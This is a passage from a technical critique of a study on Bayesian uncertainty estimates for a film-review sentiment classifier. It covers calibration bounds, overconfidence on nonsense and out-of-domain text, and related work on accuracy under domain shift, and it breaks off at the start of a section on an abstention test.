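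Judging whether a method underestimates epistemic entropy requires the value for the full posterior. For handwritten digits, Liang and colleagues approximated this value with a very long HMC run. On foreign images, that run had an average epistemic entropy of 0.713, compared with 0.459 for anchored HMC, 0.202 for SMC and 0.122 for the ensemble, so the ensemble's value is clearly an underestimate there. They describe a similar reference run for the film-review classifier but report no entropies from it. The claim that the ensemble underestimates epistemic entropy is therefore well supported for digits and plausible for the tighter prior, but not established for text with a prior variance of 1.

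### The calibration figures

Liang and colleagues also report how well each method is calibrated on film reviews, but these numbers can't be right under the usual definitions. Expected calibration error is computed by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of correct labels, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one.

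The two measures constrain each other. Let c be the classifier's confidence in its label, and let a be 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With two classes, (c − a)² always equals (p − y)². If p is 0.3 and the review is positive, for instance, the classifier has a confidence of 0.7 in the wrong label, and both squares are 0.49. The gap in a group is the size of the mean of c − a, and the square of a mean can't exceed the mean of the squares. Averaging over the groups gives

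(expected calibration error)² ≤ Brier score.

For the point estimate with a prior variance of 1, the Brier score is 0.087, so the calibration error can be at most 0.295, but the reported value is 0.435. With the tighter prior, the Brier score is 0.120, which gives a limit of 0.347, and the reported value is 0.439. The calibration errors reported for the ensemble and the samplers also exceed their limits. Across both experiments, the reported calibration errors range from about 0.37 to 0.44 and the Brier scores from about 0.08 to 0.12. Some researchers sum the squared differences over both classes, which doubles the Brier score. If Liang and colleagues did this, the limits would be even lower.

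The mistake is more likely in the calibration errors than in the Brier scores, which are reasonable for a classifier that is right about 88% of the time. It may also be specific to two-class problems, because the reported calibration errors are at most 0.065 in an experiment with ten image classes. For the samplers, the reported error is close to the accuracy minus 0.5. For example, HMC with s = 0.35 has an accuracy of 0.888 and a reported error of 0.389. That could happen if the code compared accuracy with the average probability of the positive class instead of with confidence, since that average would be about 0.5 on a balanced test set. But this doesn't explain the point estimate, whose reported error doesn't match its accuracy minus 0.5, which is 0.380.

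The other columns still allow a rough check of calibration. Liang and colleagues report the log loss, which is the mean negative log of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. For a calibrated classifier, the log loss should equal the mean total entropy, apart from random variation. If the log loss is lower than the entropy, the classifier is right more often than its confidence implies.

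With a prior variance of 1, the point estimate has a mean total entropy of 0.306 on film reviews and a log loss of 0.285, which suggests slight underconfidence. The gap is wider with the tighter prior, where the entropy is 0.503 and the log loss is 0.391. At that entropy, the point estimate's mean confidence can't be above 0.80, yet it labels 84.5% of the reviews correctly. HMC is even more underconfident with the tighter prior, with an accuracy of 86.7% and a mean confidence of at most about 0.80. So at least part of the high entropy on foreign text in the tighter-prior experiment is a general lack of confidence that also affects film reviews.

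## Why meaningless text can still get a confident answer

With a prior variance of 1, the point estimate's entropy on filler strings averages 0.546 nats, but we can't tell from this average how confident the classifier is on individual strings. Almost 30% of them could have a confidence of 0.95 if the rest had a probability of exactly 0.5. Liang and colleagues don't report the spread, but the details they give about the classifier are enough to explain how a string of Latin words can get a confident label, and why averaging over several classifiers may do little to prevent it.

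### One direction out of 768

Since only the gap between the two scores matters, one can subtract the negative class's weights and constant from those of the positive class, which leaves a single list of weights w and a single constant b. The gap for an embedding x is then

g = w·x + b, where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈,

and the probability of a positive label is σ(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

The vector w is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and w·x measures how far the embedding lies along it. The classifier confidently labels a text positive if its embedding lies far enough in that direction, and negative if it lies far enough in the opposite direction. The embedding's position along directions at right angles to w doesn't affect the label or the confidence.

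Suppose that embeddings have two numbers instead of 768, and that film reviews differ only in the first number and always have zero as the second. Suppose also that training gives w = (4, 0) and b = 0.

| Text | Embedding | Gap | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable film review | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Unfavourable film review | (−0.5, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Filler string A | (0.5, −0.8) | 2 | 0.88 |
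| Filler string B | (0, −0.8) | 0 | 0.50 |

Both filler strings are unlike any film review, as their second numbers show. But the second weight is zero, so the classifier ignores this difference and gives string A the same probability as the favourable review. It gives string B an even split because that string happens to lie midway along the first direction, as a film review with mixed opinions could.

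The zero weight is a normal result of training. The second number never varies in the film reviews, so changing its weight would not improve any prediction, and the prior pulls the weight to zero. Training a classifier to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews does not require it to learn what separates reviews from other text. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this general problem and write that measuring the distance to the training data is arguably the only reliable way to detect foreign text, though they hope that Bayesian methods can improve detection more efficiently.

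Meaningless strings don't necessarily lie near the middle. The language model returns an embedding for any string, and some filler words may resemble words with a sentiment. "Dolor", for instance, means pain in Latin and Spanish. Comparing filler strings with and without "dolor" would show whether the word affects the gap.

### Averaging over plausible classifiers

Across the plausible values of w and b in a Bayesian average, the gap for a given text has a mean m and a variance. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights and the constant, and x has an extra 1 at the end to multiply the constant, the variance is x′Σx. This is a sum over all pairs of embedding numbers, each pair multiplied by the covariance of its two weights. If the gap has a roughly normal distribution, a standard approximation for the averaged probability is

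P(positive) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + π·Var/8)).

If a text has a mean gap of 2 and the variance is 0, all the classifiers agree and the probability is σ(2), or 0.88. With a variance of 4, the denominator is √2.57, or 1.60, and the probability falls to σ(1.25), or 0.78. In this approximation, averaging moves the prediction towards 0.5 but never past it, so a nonsense string that the average classifier classifies as positive is still labelled positive, with less confidence.

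The variance can reflect how unfamiliar a text is, which a single classifier can't do. In the invented example, the film reviews contain no information about the second weight, so its posterior is the same as its prior. If each class's weight has a prior variance of 1, the difference between the two classes' weights has a variance of 2. String A's second number is −0.8, which adds 0.8² × 2 = 1.28 to the variance of its gap. If we ignore the uncertainty about the first weight and the constant, the probability for string A falls from 0.88 to 0.84, while the favourable film review stays at 0.88.

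This change is in the right direction but small. With a prior variance of 0.025, the second number adds only 0.032 to the variance, and the probability for string A still rounds to 0.88. A Bayesian classifier whose prior allows only small weights can therefore be nearly as confident about nonsense as a classifier that uses a point estimate.

### How much disagreement the prior allows

Liang and colleagues don't give an upper limit for epistemic entropy, but a short calculation from their prior yields one. Recall that the anchored samplers use a prior centred on the point estimate, with a variance of s × v for each weight. The gap depends on differences between two weights, each of which has a variance of 2sv. Before the sampler sees any data, the variance of the gap is therefore

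Var = 2sv(|x|² + 1),

where |x| is the length of the embedding and the 1 comes from the constant. For a linear classifier, the training data can only reduce this variance.

The next step turns the variance of the gap into epistemic entropy. If a gap changes by a small amount, the probability p changes by about p(1 − p) times that amount, so the variance of the probability is about [p(1 − p)]² × Var. Epistemic entropy is the entropy of the mean probability minus the mean entropy. For a small spread, this difference is half the curvature of the entropy function times the variance of the probability. The curvature has a size of 1/(p(1 − p)), which gives

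epistemic entropy ≈ p(1 − p) × Var / 2.

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 1/4. Epistemic entropy is then at most Var/8, or

sv(|x|² + 1) / 4.

(Var/8 is also a limit when the spread is large, because the curvature of log(1 + exp(g)) never exceeds 1/4.)

With s = 0.1, v = 0.025 and embeddings of length one, the ceiling is 0.00125 nats, about 0.2% of the maximum total entropy. The same ceiling applies to film reviews and filler if their embeddings have the same length. Even with s = 1, a prior ten times as wide, it would be only 0.0125 nats. The near-zero values that Liang and colleagues found with the tighter prior therefore result largely from the prior and the anchoring.

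The calculation assumes that the classifier is linear in its weights, that its embeddings have length one and that the sampler draws accurately from the posterior. The raw review records, which usually have the highest epistemic entropy of the five foreign sets, provide a check:

| s | v | Ceiling at length one | HMC, 10 sets of weights | HMC, 80 sets of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.00125 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
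| 0.1 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.073 | 0.079 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.175 | 0.084 | 0.091 |

The values in three of the four rows are below the ceiling. Those in the second row are slightly above it, so at least one assumption must be wrong there. Embeddings a little longer than one would be enough to explain this, since a length of 1.08 raises the ceiling to 0.054. Liang and colleagues don't state the embedding length.

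But length can't explain the whole pattern. Between the first row and the second, v and the ceiling both increase by a factor of 40, whatever the length. Epistemic entropy should increase by less than that, because the data restrict a wide prior more than a narrow one. The reported values instead increase by a factor of about 100 with 10 sets of weights and 73 with 80 sets. Probably either at least one run was too short to sample its posterior accurately, or a setting differed from the description. The ceiling explains why the values with the tighter prior are so small, but the exact figures may depend on the sampler as well as the posterior.

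### Why the ensemble's members disagree at all

The deep ensemble has no such anchor, and its disagreement has a different source. Each member is the result of a training run that tries to minimise

−[log P(y₁|x₁) + … + log P(yₙ|xₙ)] + |θ|² / (2v),

where θ stands for all 1,538 weights and constants. The first part penalises low probabilities for the correct labels and the second, which comes from the prior, penalises large weights. For a linear classifier, the first part is convex: on a straight line between any two settings of the weights, it never rises above a straight-line interpolation between its values at the ends. A convex function can have a flat bottom, and this one does, because adding the same amount to a weight in both classes leaves every gap unchanged. The second part curves upwards in every direction, so the sum has exactly one lowest point.

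This is why complete training runs would all end with the same weights. Separate runs of a network with hidden layers, however, can settle at different low points.

The rest of the explanation is an inference from the training set-up, not something that Liang and colleagues tested. The members' random starting weights are based on the prior, and early stopping leaves some of the differences between them in place. In directions in which film reviews vary, the data quickly pull all the members towards similar weights. In directions in which they don't vary, only the prior pulls, and its pull is proportional to 1/v. If τ is the step size times the number of steps, the variance left over from the random starts in such a direction is roughly

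v × exp(−2τ/v).

A larger v increases this variance because the members start further apart and move together more slowly. If τ is 0.04, members with v = 1 keep 92% of their starting variance in these directions. With v = 0.025, the starting variance is one-fortieth as large and the members keep only 4% of it, so the remaining variance is about 900 times as large with v = 1. The ensemble's reported epistemic entropy is 890 times as high with v = 1 on appliance reviews, and between about 960 and 1,260 times as high on the other foreign sets. The value of τ was chosen to fit, so the match isn't evidence for the formula, but it does show that random starts and early stopping could produce a difference this large.

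The same mechanism would explain why the ensemble with the tighter prior disagrees more about film reviews than about foreign text. The tighter prior removes most of the differences between members in the directions that only foreign text occupies. Members can still differ in the directions in which film reviews vary, because they process the reviews in different orders and may stop training at different times.

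It may also explain why Liang and colleagues report two sets of ensemble results for v = 1, one with about half the epistemic entropy of the other. The results with lower epistemic entropy also have total entropy closer to the point estimate's on all five foreign sets. On appliance reviews, for example, their total entropy is 0.425, compared with 0.450 for the other results and 0.407 for the point estimate. Longer training would have both effects because it would bring the ensemble members closer to each other and to the single best setting.

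The ensemble's response to filler with v = 1 may therefore come partly from weights that training has barely changed. This isn't necessarily a defect. The correct posterior is the prior in any direction about which the data provide no information, and members that still have their random starting weights are spread out much as that posterior would be. But this similarity depends on when training stops. Training the same ensemble for longer could improve its fit to the film reviews and also remove its uncertainty about filler.

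### Far from the training data

The gap grows with the length of the embedding, so a linear classifier becomes arbitrarily confident as the input moves outwards along any line on which w·x isn't zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that networks with hidden ReLU layers also almost always make highly confident predictions far from the training data.

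*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extended the result to inputs that are extreme in only one number, and to groups of networks. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input. If only one number in the input keeps growing, the input can't leave a region and later return, because a convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Since there are finitely many regions, the input must eventually stay in one. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate, the gap between the two fastest-growing scores widens without limit, and the probability of one class approaches 1. The proof assumes that every score changes as the number grows and that no two scores change at the same rate.

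Using several networks doesn't avoid this. Each approaches a fixed prediction, so the averaged probability does too, and Ulmer and Cinà prove that total entropy and epistemic entropy also settle at fixed values. For a linear classifier, take the earlier text with a mean gap of 2 and a variance of 4. If its embedding is scaled up and the constants are ignored, the mean and standard deviation of the gap grow in proportion. Every classifier's probability of a positive label then approaches 0 or 1, and for about 84% of them it approaches 1. The averaged probability settles near 0.84 and the total entropy near 0.44 nats, all of it epistemic, whereas a point estimate would approach a probability of 1 and an entropy of 0. Disagreement between classifiers thus prevents complete certainty, but a text twice as far away gets practically the same score.

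Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the theory on synthetic data, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. They plotted the uncertainty of a single network, a network with randomly disabled units, an ordinary ensemble and an anchored ensemble. The first three had large areas of constant uncertainty stretching away from the data. The anchored ensemble's areas were less uniform, which they suggest is because its training encourages its members to differ.

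An anchored ensemble pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior, whereas the anchored samplers described earlier share one anchor, the point estimate. For the film-review classifier, separate anchors would solve the problem that convexity creates by giving each member's loss a different minimum. In directions without data, that minimum would be at the member's own anchor, so the members would still disagree about unfamiliar text even after complete training.

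The theory describes a limit that an embedding may never approach. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence can't become arbitrarily high when the inputs are bounded. If all embeddings have length one, filler is no further from the origin than a film review, and the gap can't exceed |w| + |b| in size. The middling average entropy on filler is consistent with embeddings that don't lie far out along w. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether their results extend to discrete inputs, such as words, or to GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU common in language models. Their theorem therefore applies more directly to a classifier that receives embeddings than to the whole process from words to label.

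Changing how a classifier is trained can reduce its confidence on strange inputs. Hein and colleagues propose a method, similar to adversarial training, for bounded inputs such as images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes the method as penalising high confidence on inputs from outside the training distribution, including at the point near each input where confidence is highest. Hein and colleagues report that it greatly reduces confidence far from the training data without hurting accuracy on the original task.

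### Inputs reduced to a few words

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) searched for short inputs on which a model kept its original answer, rather than testing random filler. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word that matters least to the model's confidence, for as long as the prediction stays the same. They also followed several possible orders of removal at once to find even shorter inputs.

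The experiments covered three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a picture. The shortened questions averaged 2.27 words for paragraphs and 2.30 for pictures, and the shortened sentences averaged 1.50. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

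Unlike the model, people often couldn't answer correctly from the reduced inputs. Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly and gave crowd workers either the original or the reduced version. On the paragraph questions, workers scored 80.6 with the originals and 31.7 with the reduced versions. On the picture questions, their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. When workers compared the reduced inputs with versions randomly cut to the same length, their preferences split almost evenly on most tasks.

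Removing words from a text can raise a classifier's confidence. Suppose a classifier averages a score for each word, as the film-review classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel in effect did before adding its constant. A six-word text with one score of 3 and five scores of 0 has a gap of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. The word that scores 3 has, on its own, a gap of 3 and a probability of 0.95. Averages of fewer words also vary more, so such a classifier would give extreme scores to one-word filler strings more often than to ten-word strings. All-mpnet-base-v2 combines words in a more complicated way, and only a test would show whether the same is true of it.

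Feng and colleagues report "similar results" for sentiment analysis on the IMDb reviews but give no figures. Sentiment results are also harder to interpret, because a confident positive label is reasonable for a review reduced to "wonderful", whereas no one can answer a question reduced to "did". They therefore chose to present tasks with paired inputs, where the missing information is obvious.

Input reduction finds its examples by search, which matters when comparing these results with those on filler. It shows that confident answers to nonsense exist close to ordinary inputs, but not how often a randomly chosen string would get one. The models were also recurrent networks that predate the current generation of language models, so the lengths and confidence values may not carry over. The effect wasn't limited to one network, though. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced inputs from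 the sentence task to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time.

Overfitting didn't seem to be the cause either, since versions of the paragraph model saved earlier in training behaved similarly. Feng and colleagues also argue that rescaling confidence to match overall accuracy wouldn't help, because it adjusts the scores as a whole, not those on particular strange inputs.

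Further training that rewarded high entropy on the reduced inputs did help. Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by less than one percentage point on each task, and the average length of the reduced paragraph questions rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words. The workers' score on those questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6, so the longer versions contained more of what a person would need. Training on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths did not produce this improvement. By analogy, adding random lorem ipsum to a sentiment classifier's training data might lower its confidence on lorem ipsum but not on other fragments.

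## Whether sentiment learned from movies carries over to products

Appliance reviews express opinions, so a classifier trained on film reviews can label them correctly. How confident it should be in those labels depends on how often they are right. Several researchers have measured how well classifiers do on reviews from a new source, including some classifiers trained on film reviews and tested on restaurant or product reviews.

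### Words that change their sentiment

Some expressions, such as "terrible" and "a waste of money", are negative about almost anything a customer can buy, whether a film or a dishwasher. The sentiment of other words depends on the subject. Turney's (2002) example, which *Measuring Praise and Criticism* repeats, is "unpredictable", which can praise a film's plot but is a complaint about a car's steering.

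Films and products also differ in how the details of a review relate to its verdict. In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, Turney classified reviews by the average sentiment of their phrases and found film reviews hard to classify, because a favourable review may describe unpleasant scenes, which lower its average. Car and bank reviews are easier because a product or service with good parts is usually good overall. A classifier trained on film reviews may therefore learn to give little weight to descriptions of things going wrong, even though a problem such as a flooded kitchen is often the main reason for the verdict in an appliance review.

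For a model that processes words in isolation, "unpredictable" is a case of concept shift, because the same input has a different sentiment in movie and product reviews. But the sentence "the steering is unpredictable" is a complaint in either. For a model that uses the whole text, moving from movie to product reviews is therefore closer to covariate shift, and the loss of accuracy should depend on how well the model represents context.

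Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) studied this problem in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, using Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Going from DVD reviews to appliance reviews comes close to going from film reviews to appliance reviews. They note in the abstract that labelling reviews for every domain is impractical. Their method, structural correspondence learning, needs labels from one domain and unlabelled text from both. It starts with words such as "excellent" that are common in both domains and learns which other words tend to occur with them. If "leaks" in appliance reviews occurs with the same common words as "boring" in film reviews, the classifier can treat the two alike, even if no labelled review contains "leaks".

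### Accuracy on another source

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained several kinds of model on IMDb and tested them on SST-2, which contains short film reviews by professional critics. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| Average of word2vec vectors | 84.8 | 68.5 |
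| LSTM on word2vec vectors | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 91.0 |

Word2vec represents each word as a fixed list of numbers, and an LSTM is a neural network that processes these lists in order. BERT and RoBERTa are language models that learned to represent words in context from large amounts of unlabelled text. The LSTM and BERT differ in accuracy by two points on IMDb, the training source, but by 24 on SST-2, so accuracy on the training source does not reliably predict accuracy elsewhere.

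The amount of unlabelled text doesn't explain BERT's advantage. BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens and GloVe, another set of word vectors, from about 840 billion, yet classifiers built on GloVe lost more accuracy than BERT. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the text and the way the models learned from it partly explain the advantage.

They also trained RoBERTa on Yelp reviews of one cuisine and tested it on another, which changed its accuracy by between −2.2 and +0.4 points. On Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict one to five stars, BERT Base generalized well from men's to women's clothing but poorly from baby clothing to music. Films and appliances probably differ at least as much as baby clothing and music do.

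Two other studies compare reviews of different kinds of business or product. Mena, Pujol and Vitrià (2020), in *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability*, trained small classifiers on averaged word2vec vectors. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, fine-tuned BERT Base and averaged results over five runs. In the table, the accuracies come from Mena and colleagues and the F1 scores from Chrysostomou and Aletras, all on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column shows the score for the same kind of classifier trained on data from the new source.

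| Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Score on training source | Score on new source | Score if trained on new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | Accuracy | 83.3 | 82.1 | 89.2 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | Accuracy | 89.2 | 77.1 | 83.3 |
| Amazon electronics | Amazon music | Accuracy | 86.4 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| Amazon music | Amazon electronics | Accuracy | 93.1 | 79.9 | 86.4 |
| IMDb | Yelp | F1 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 96.9 |
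| IMDb | SST-2 | F1 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 90.1 |

The IMDb classifier's F1 is only 0.1 points lower on Yelp than on IMDb, but it is 5.9 points below the 96.9 that BERT reaches when trained on Yelp reviews. Yelp reviews are easier to classify, which masks the loss from training on film reviews. The 0.1-point drop that Arora and colleagues found for RoBERTa on Yelp could mask a similar loss.

The Amazon results show the same problem more clearly. The electronics classifier does better on music than on electronics, while the music classifier scores 13.2 points lower on electronics than on music. When tested on the other product type, each does worse than a classifier trained on that type, by 2.7 points for the electronics classifier and 6.5 for the music classifier.

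The last column is also an imperfect standard, because the training sets differ in size. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained on 476,000 Yelp reviews but only 20,000 from IMDb, which may account for part of the 5.9 points. Size can't explain the music classifier's shortfall, because it had over seven times as many training reviews as the electronics classifier.

Neutral reviews make the task harder. Chrysostomou and Aletras also trained BERT to sort Amazon reviews into negative, neutral and positive. Its F1 was 70 to 72 on the product category it was trained on, and 3.3 to 10.7 points lower on other categories. In the binary tests, Mena and colleagues counted three-star reviews as positive, which probably makes some "positive" reviews hard to recognise.

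BERT and RoBERTa belong to the same generation of models as all-mpnet-base-v2, so their results are relevant to the appliance test. However, Liang and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained only a linear layer, whereas fine-tuning changes the whole model. The BERT and RoBERTa results are less relevant to current large language models, which can label a review from an instruction without any training on IMDb. In that case, film reviews are no longer the in-domain text.

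Liang and colleagues don't report accuracy on appliance reviews, although the star ratings would allow it. One could count one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive, and leave out three-star reviews, much as the IMDb data leave out the middle scores. With 5,000 reviews, the standard error of the accuracy would be at most 0.7 percentage points, or slightly more after leaving some out. If 85% of the remaining reviews were positive, a classifier that called every review positive would be 85% accurate, so accuracy should be reported separately for positive and negative reviews. Comparing the film classifier with one trained on appliance reviews would show how much accuracy it loses by having learned from films.

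### Predicting accuracy from similarity

A new source often has no labels, so it would be useful to estimate accuracy from the texts alone. Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, tested whether accuracy is higher when the test texts resemble the training texts. For sentiment, they fine-tuned BERT Base on samples of IMDb, SST-2 and Yelp, each with 3,310 training texts and 909 test texts. To compare two sets, they drew 20 texts from each and averaged the similarity of the 400 pairs. One of their measures was the cosine similarity of word2vec vectors, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction.

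The classifier trained on IMDb had an accuracy of 0.90 on IMDb, 0.87 on Yelp and 0.17 on SST-2. The last figure is suspicious because guessing on balanced data with two classes would give 0.50. All four transfers to or from SST-2 scored between 0.16 and 0.21, yet the classifier trained and tested on SST-2 scored 0.89. Most likely, the 0 and 1 labels in the SST-2 data had the opposite meanings from those in the other datasets. Reversing them would give accuracies between 0.79 and 0.84, which are close to what other researchers found.

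With this correction, cosine similarity predicts the right order for the IMDb classifier but exactly the wrong order for the SST-2 classifier:

| Trained on | Tested on | Cosine similarity | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | IMDb | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

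The short texts in SST-2 may explain this. An average of a few word vectors varies more than an average of hundreds, so two short reviews can look dissimilar even if they come from the same source.

Across all four tasks in the study, Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the effort needed to turn one distribution into another, was the measure that correlated most consistently with accuracy. Its rank correlation was in the right direction in 10 of 12 cases. But each case has only three test sets, and a random order would give the right direction about half the time. Pokharel and Agrawal also compared four measures, which makes it more likely that one would do well by chance. The suspected label error affects the sentiment cases as well.

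A more basic problem is that overall similarity doesn't account for how words affect the label, so it may not predict accuracy. Words like "film" and "dishwasher" make two sources less similar but have little effect on the label. A word like "unpredictable" makes them more similar when it occurs in both, but it can cause errors because it may be praise in a movie review and criticism in a product review.

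### Calibration on Yelp reviews

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, tested whether an IMDb classifier's confidence remains accurate on reviews from another source. They fine-tuned mDeBERTaV3, a multilingual language model, on 25,000 IMDb reviews and tested it on 12,500 others and on 19,000 Yelp reviews. The expected calibration error was 4.42 percentage points on IMDb and 4.69 on Yelp, with a standard deviation of 1.20 over five runs on Yelp, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

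Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the scores for all texts by one number that the researcher chooses using labelled validation data, here from IMDb. It reduced the error on IMDb slightly, to 4.10, but the error on Yelp was 5.10, no better than without the correction.

The method that Hashimoto and colleagues propose corrects each text separately. It finds the K training reviews whose embeddings are nearest to that of the new text, with K usually 32, and multiplies the classifier's scores by

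W = (α/K) × [exp(−d₁/τ) + … + exp(−d_K/τ)] + λ(S/K + b).

Here d₁ to d_K are the distances to those reviews, and S is how many of them have the label the classifier predicts. The other constants come from the validation data. W is small when the nearest reviews are far away or have the other label, and a small W moves the probability towards 0.5. With this method, the calibration error was 0.95 on IMDb and 1.45 on Yelp.

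Using the neighbours' labels lowered confidence more on wrong predictions than on correct ones. Without the second term, which uses those labels, mean confidence on Yelp was 0.95 for correct predictions and 0.82 for wrong ones. With it, mean confidence fell to 0.93 and 0.72. Similarity may therefore be more useful for judging a single prediction than for predicting accuracy on a whole source.

Mena and colleagues also tried to identify errors on a new source. Discarding the most uncertain 10% of Yelp predictions raised their SST-2 classifier's accuracy from 82.1% to 88.0%, and discarding 30% raised it to 94.2%. They report that their uncertainty score did better than the classifier's own entropy, but this is hard to explain from their formula. They treat the classifier's probability p as the mean of a distribution whose width depends on the text, draw samples from that distribution and compute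 the entropy of their average. With enough samples, the average is p regardless of the width, so their score would equal the classifier's own entropy. The improvement must come from the randomness of a limited sample or from a step that the paper doesn't describe.

### High accuracy and high uncertainty

In the same paper, Hashimoto and colleagues tested whether low confidence distinguishes Yelp reviews from IMDb reviews. The AUROC was 63.2 for the ordinary classifier and 71.1 for their nearest-neighbour method, where guessing scores 50. As in the test by Arora and colleagues, a classifier scores better if it has low confidence on Yelp reviews, even those it labels correctly. The nearest-neighbour method improved both detection and calibration, presumably because the ordinary classifier was overconfident on Yelp. Once a classifier is calibrated, lowering its confidence on Yelp reviews further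 would improve detection but worsen calibration.

Pei, Wang and Szarvas (2021) write in *Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention* that an ideal model should perform well on out-of-domain data but have low confidence in its predictions. Their model is a transformer, a network that uses attention weights to set how much each word affects the representation of the others. They draw these weights partly at random, so repeated runs on the same text can give different predictions.

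A small one-layer transformer trained on IMDb had an accuracy of 87.0% on IMDb and 65.0% on 500 customer reviews. One version with random attention reached 87.6% and 67.1%. With only 500 customer reviews, the standard error of each accuracy on them is about two percentage points, so the improvement there may be due to chance.

Pei and colleagues measure uncertainty by the standard deviation of accuracy over ten runs. This measure can't identify which reviews are uncertain, and it depends on the size of the test set. If predictions for different reviews vary independently, the standard deviation is proportional to 1/√n for n reviews. IMDb has 25,000 test reviews, 50 times as many as the customer set, so the standard deviation would be about seven times as high on the customer reviews even if individual predictions were equally variable on both sets. For an ordinary ensemble, it was 0.230 on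 IMDb and 1.585 on the customer reviews, a ratio of 6.9, so the increase is no evidence of greater uncertainty about unfamiliar text. For the version that reached 67.1%, the ratio was about 24, which test-set size alone doesn't explain if predictions vary independently.

Whether high accuracy and high uncertainty are compatible depends on what "high" means. The mean confidence of a calibrated classifier equals its accuracy. The entropy curve bends downwards, so its average over many texts can't exceed the entropy at their mean confidence. This gives a limit on the mean total entropy of a calibrated classifier:

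| Accuracy | Highest possible mean entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.647 |
| 80% | 0.500 |
| 88% | 0.367 |
| 95% | 0.199 |

High uncertainty is appropriate at the 65% accuracy that Pei and colleagues found, but a mean entropy of 0.5 nats would be a fault at 95% accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 appliance reviews correctly but has a confidence of 0.60 in every label. A user who checks every prediction with confidence below 0.70 by hand would have to read all 1,000 reviews to find the 50 errors.

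With a prior variance of 1, the ensemble of Liang and colleagues had an epistemic entropy of 0.045 nats on appliance reviews. This was 15 times as much as on correctly labelled film reviews, but still well below the limit of 0.199 nats. The ensemble's members could therefore disagree much more about appliances than about films, and their averaged prediction could still be calibrated at 95% accuracy.

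Greater uncertainty can also be reasonable before anyone has checked the labels. If a classifier will be 90% accurate on half of all new product categories and 60% accurate on the other half, and nobody can tell in advance which are which, a confidence of 0.75 is calibrated across all categories. It is still too low for half of them and too high for the rest. Once labels show that appliances belong to the first half, the classifier's confidence on them should rise to 0.9.

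One model can be better than another both at labelling reviews from a new source and at being less confident on text that isn't a review. These aims don't conflict when the text expresses no opinion, because it has no correct label. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on SST-2 and tested how well low confidence identified texts from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions. RoBERTa had a mean AUROC of 88.7, compared with 49.3 for an LSTM using word2vec vectors. After the same training, RoBERTa was also more accurate on IMDb reviews, with 92.8% against 78.0%. If a user also wants to flag correctly labelled product reviews as unfamiliar, a separate score could do so without lowering the confidence in the label.

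The accuracy on appliance reviews is missing, but the reported entropies limit what the mean confidence can be. The point estimate with a prior variance of 1 has a mean entropy of 0.407 nats, so its mean confidence must be between 0.71 and 0.86. If it labels more than 86% of the reviews correctly, it is underconfident, and at least part of its uncertainty is unwarranted. If it labels fewer than 71% correctly, it is overconfident despite the higher entropy. Its accuracy on film reviews is 88.0%, so it would be underconfident on appliance reviews if it did equally well on them. With the tighter prior, the mean confidence is at most 0.73, so any accuracy above 73% would make the classifier underconfident.

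## The abstention test and its rule that unfamiliar means wrong

When a label is likely to be wrong, a system can abstain and leave the text to a person. Liang and colleagues used the appliance test set to measure how well each method's uncertainty scores support that decision. They trained a second classifier to predict when to reject the first one's label. When they graded the second classifier, they counted every label the first one gave to unfamiliar text as an error, even if it had labeled an appliance review correctly.

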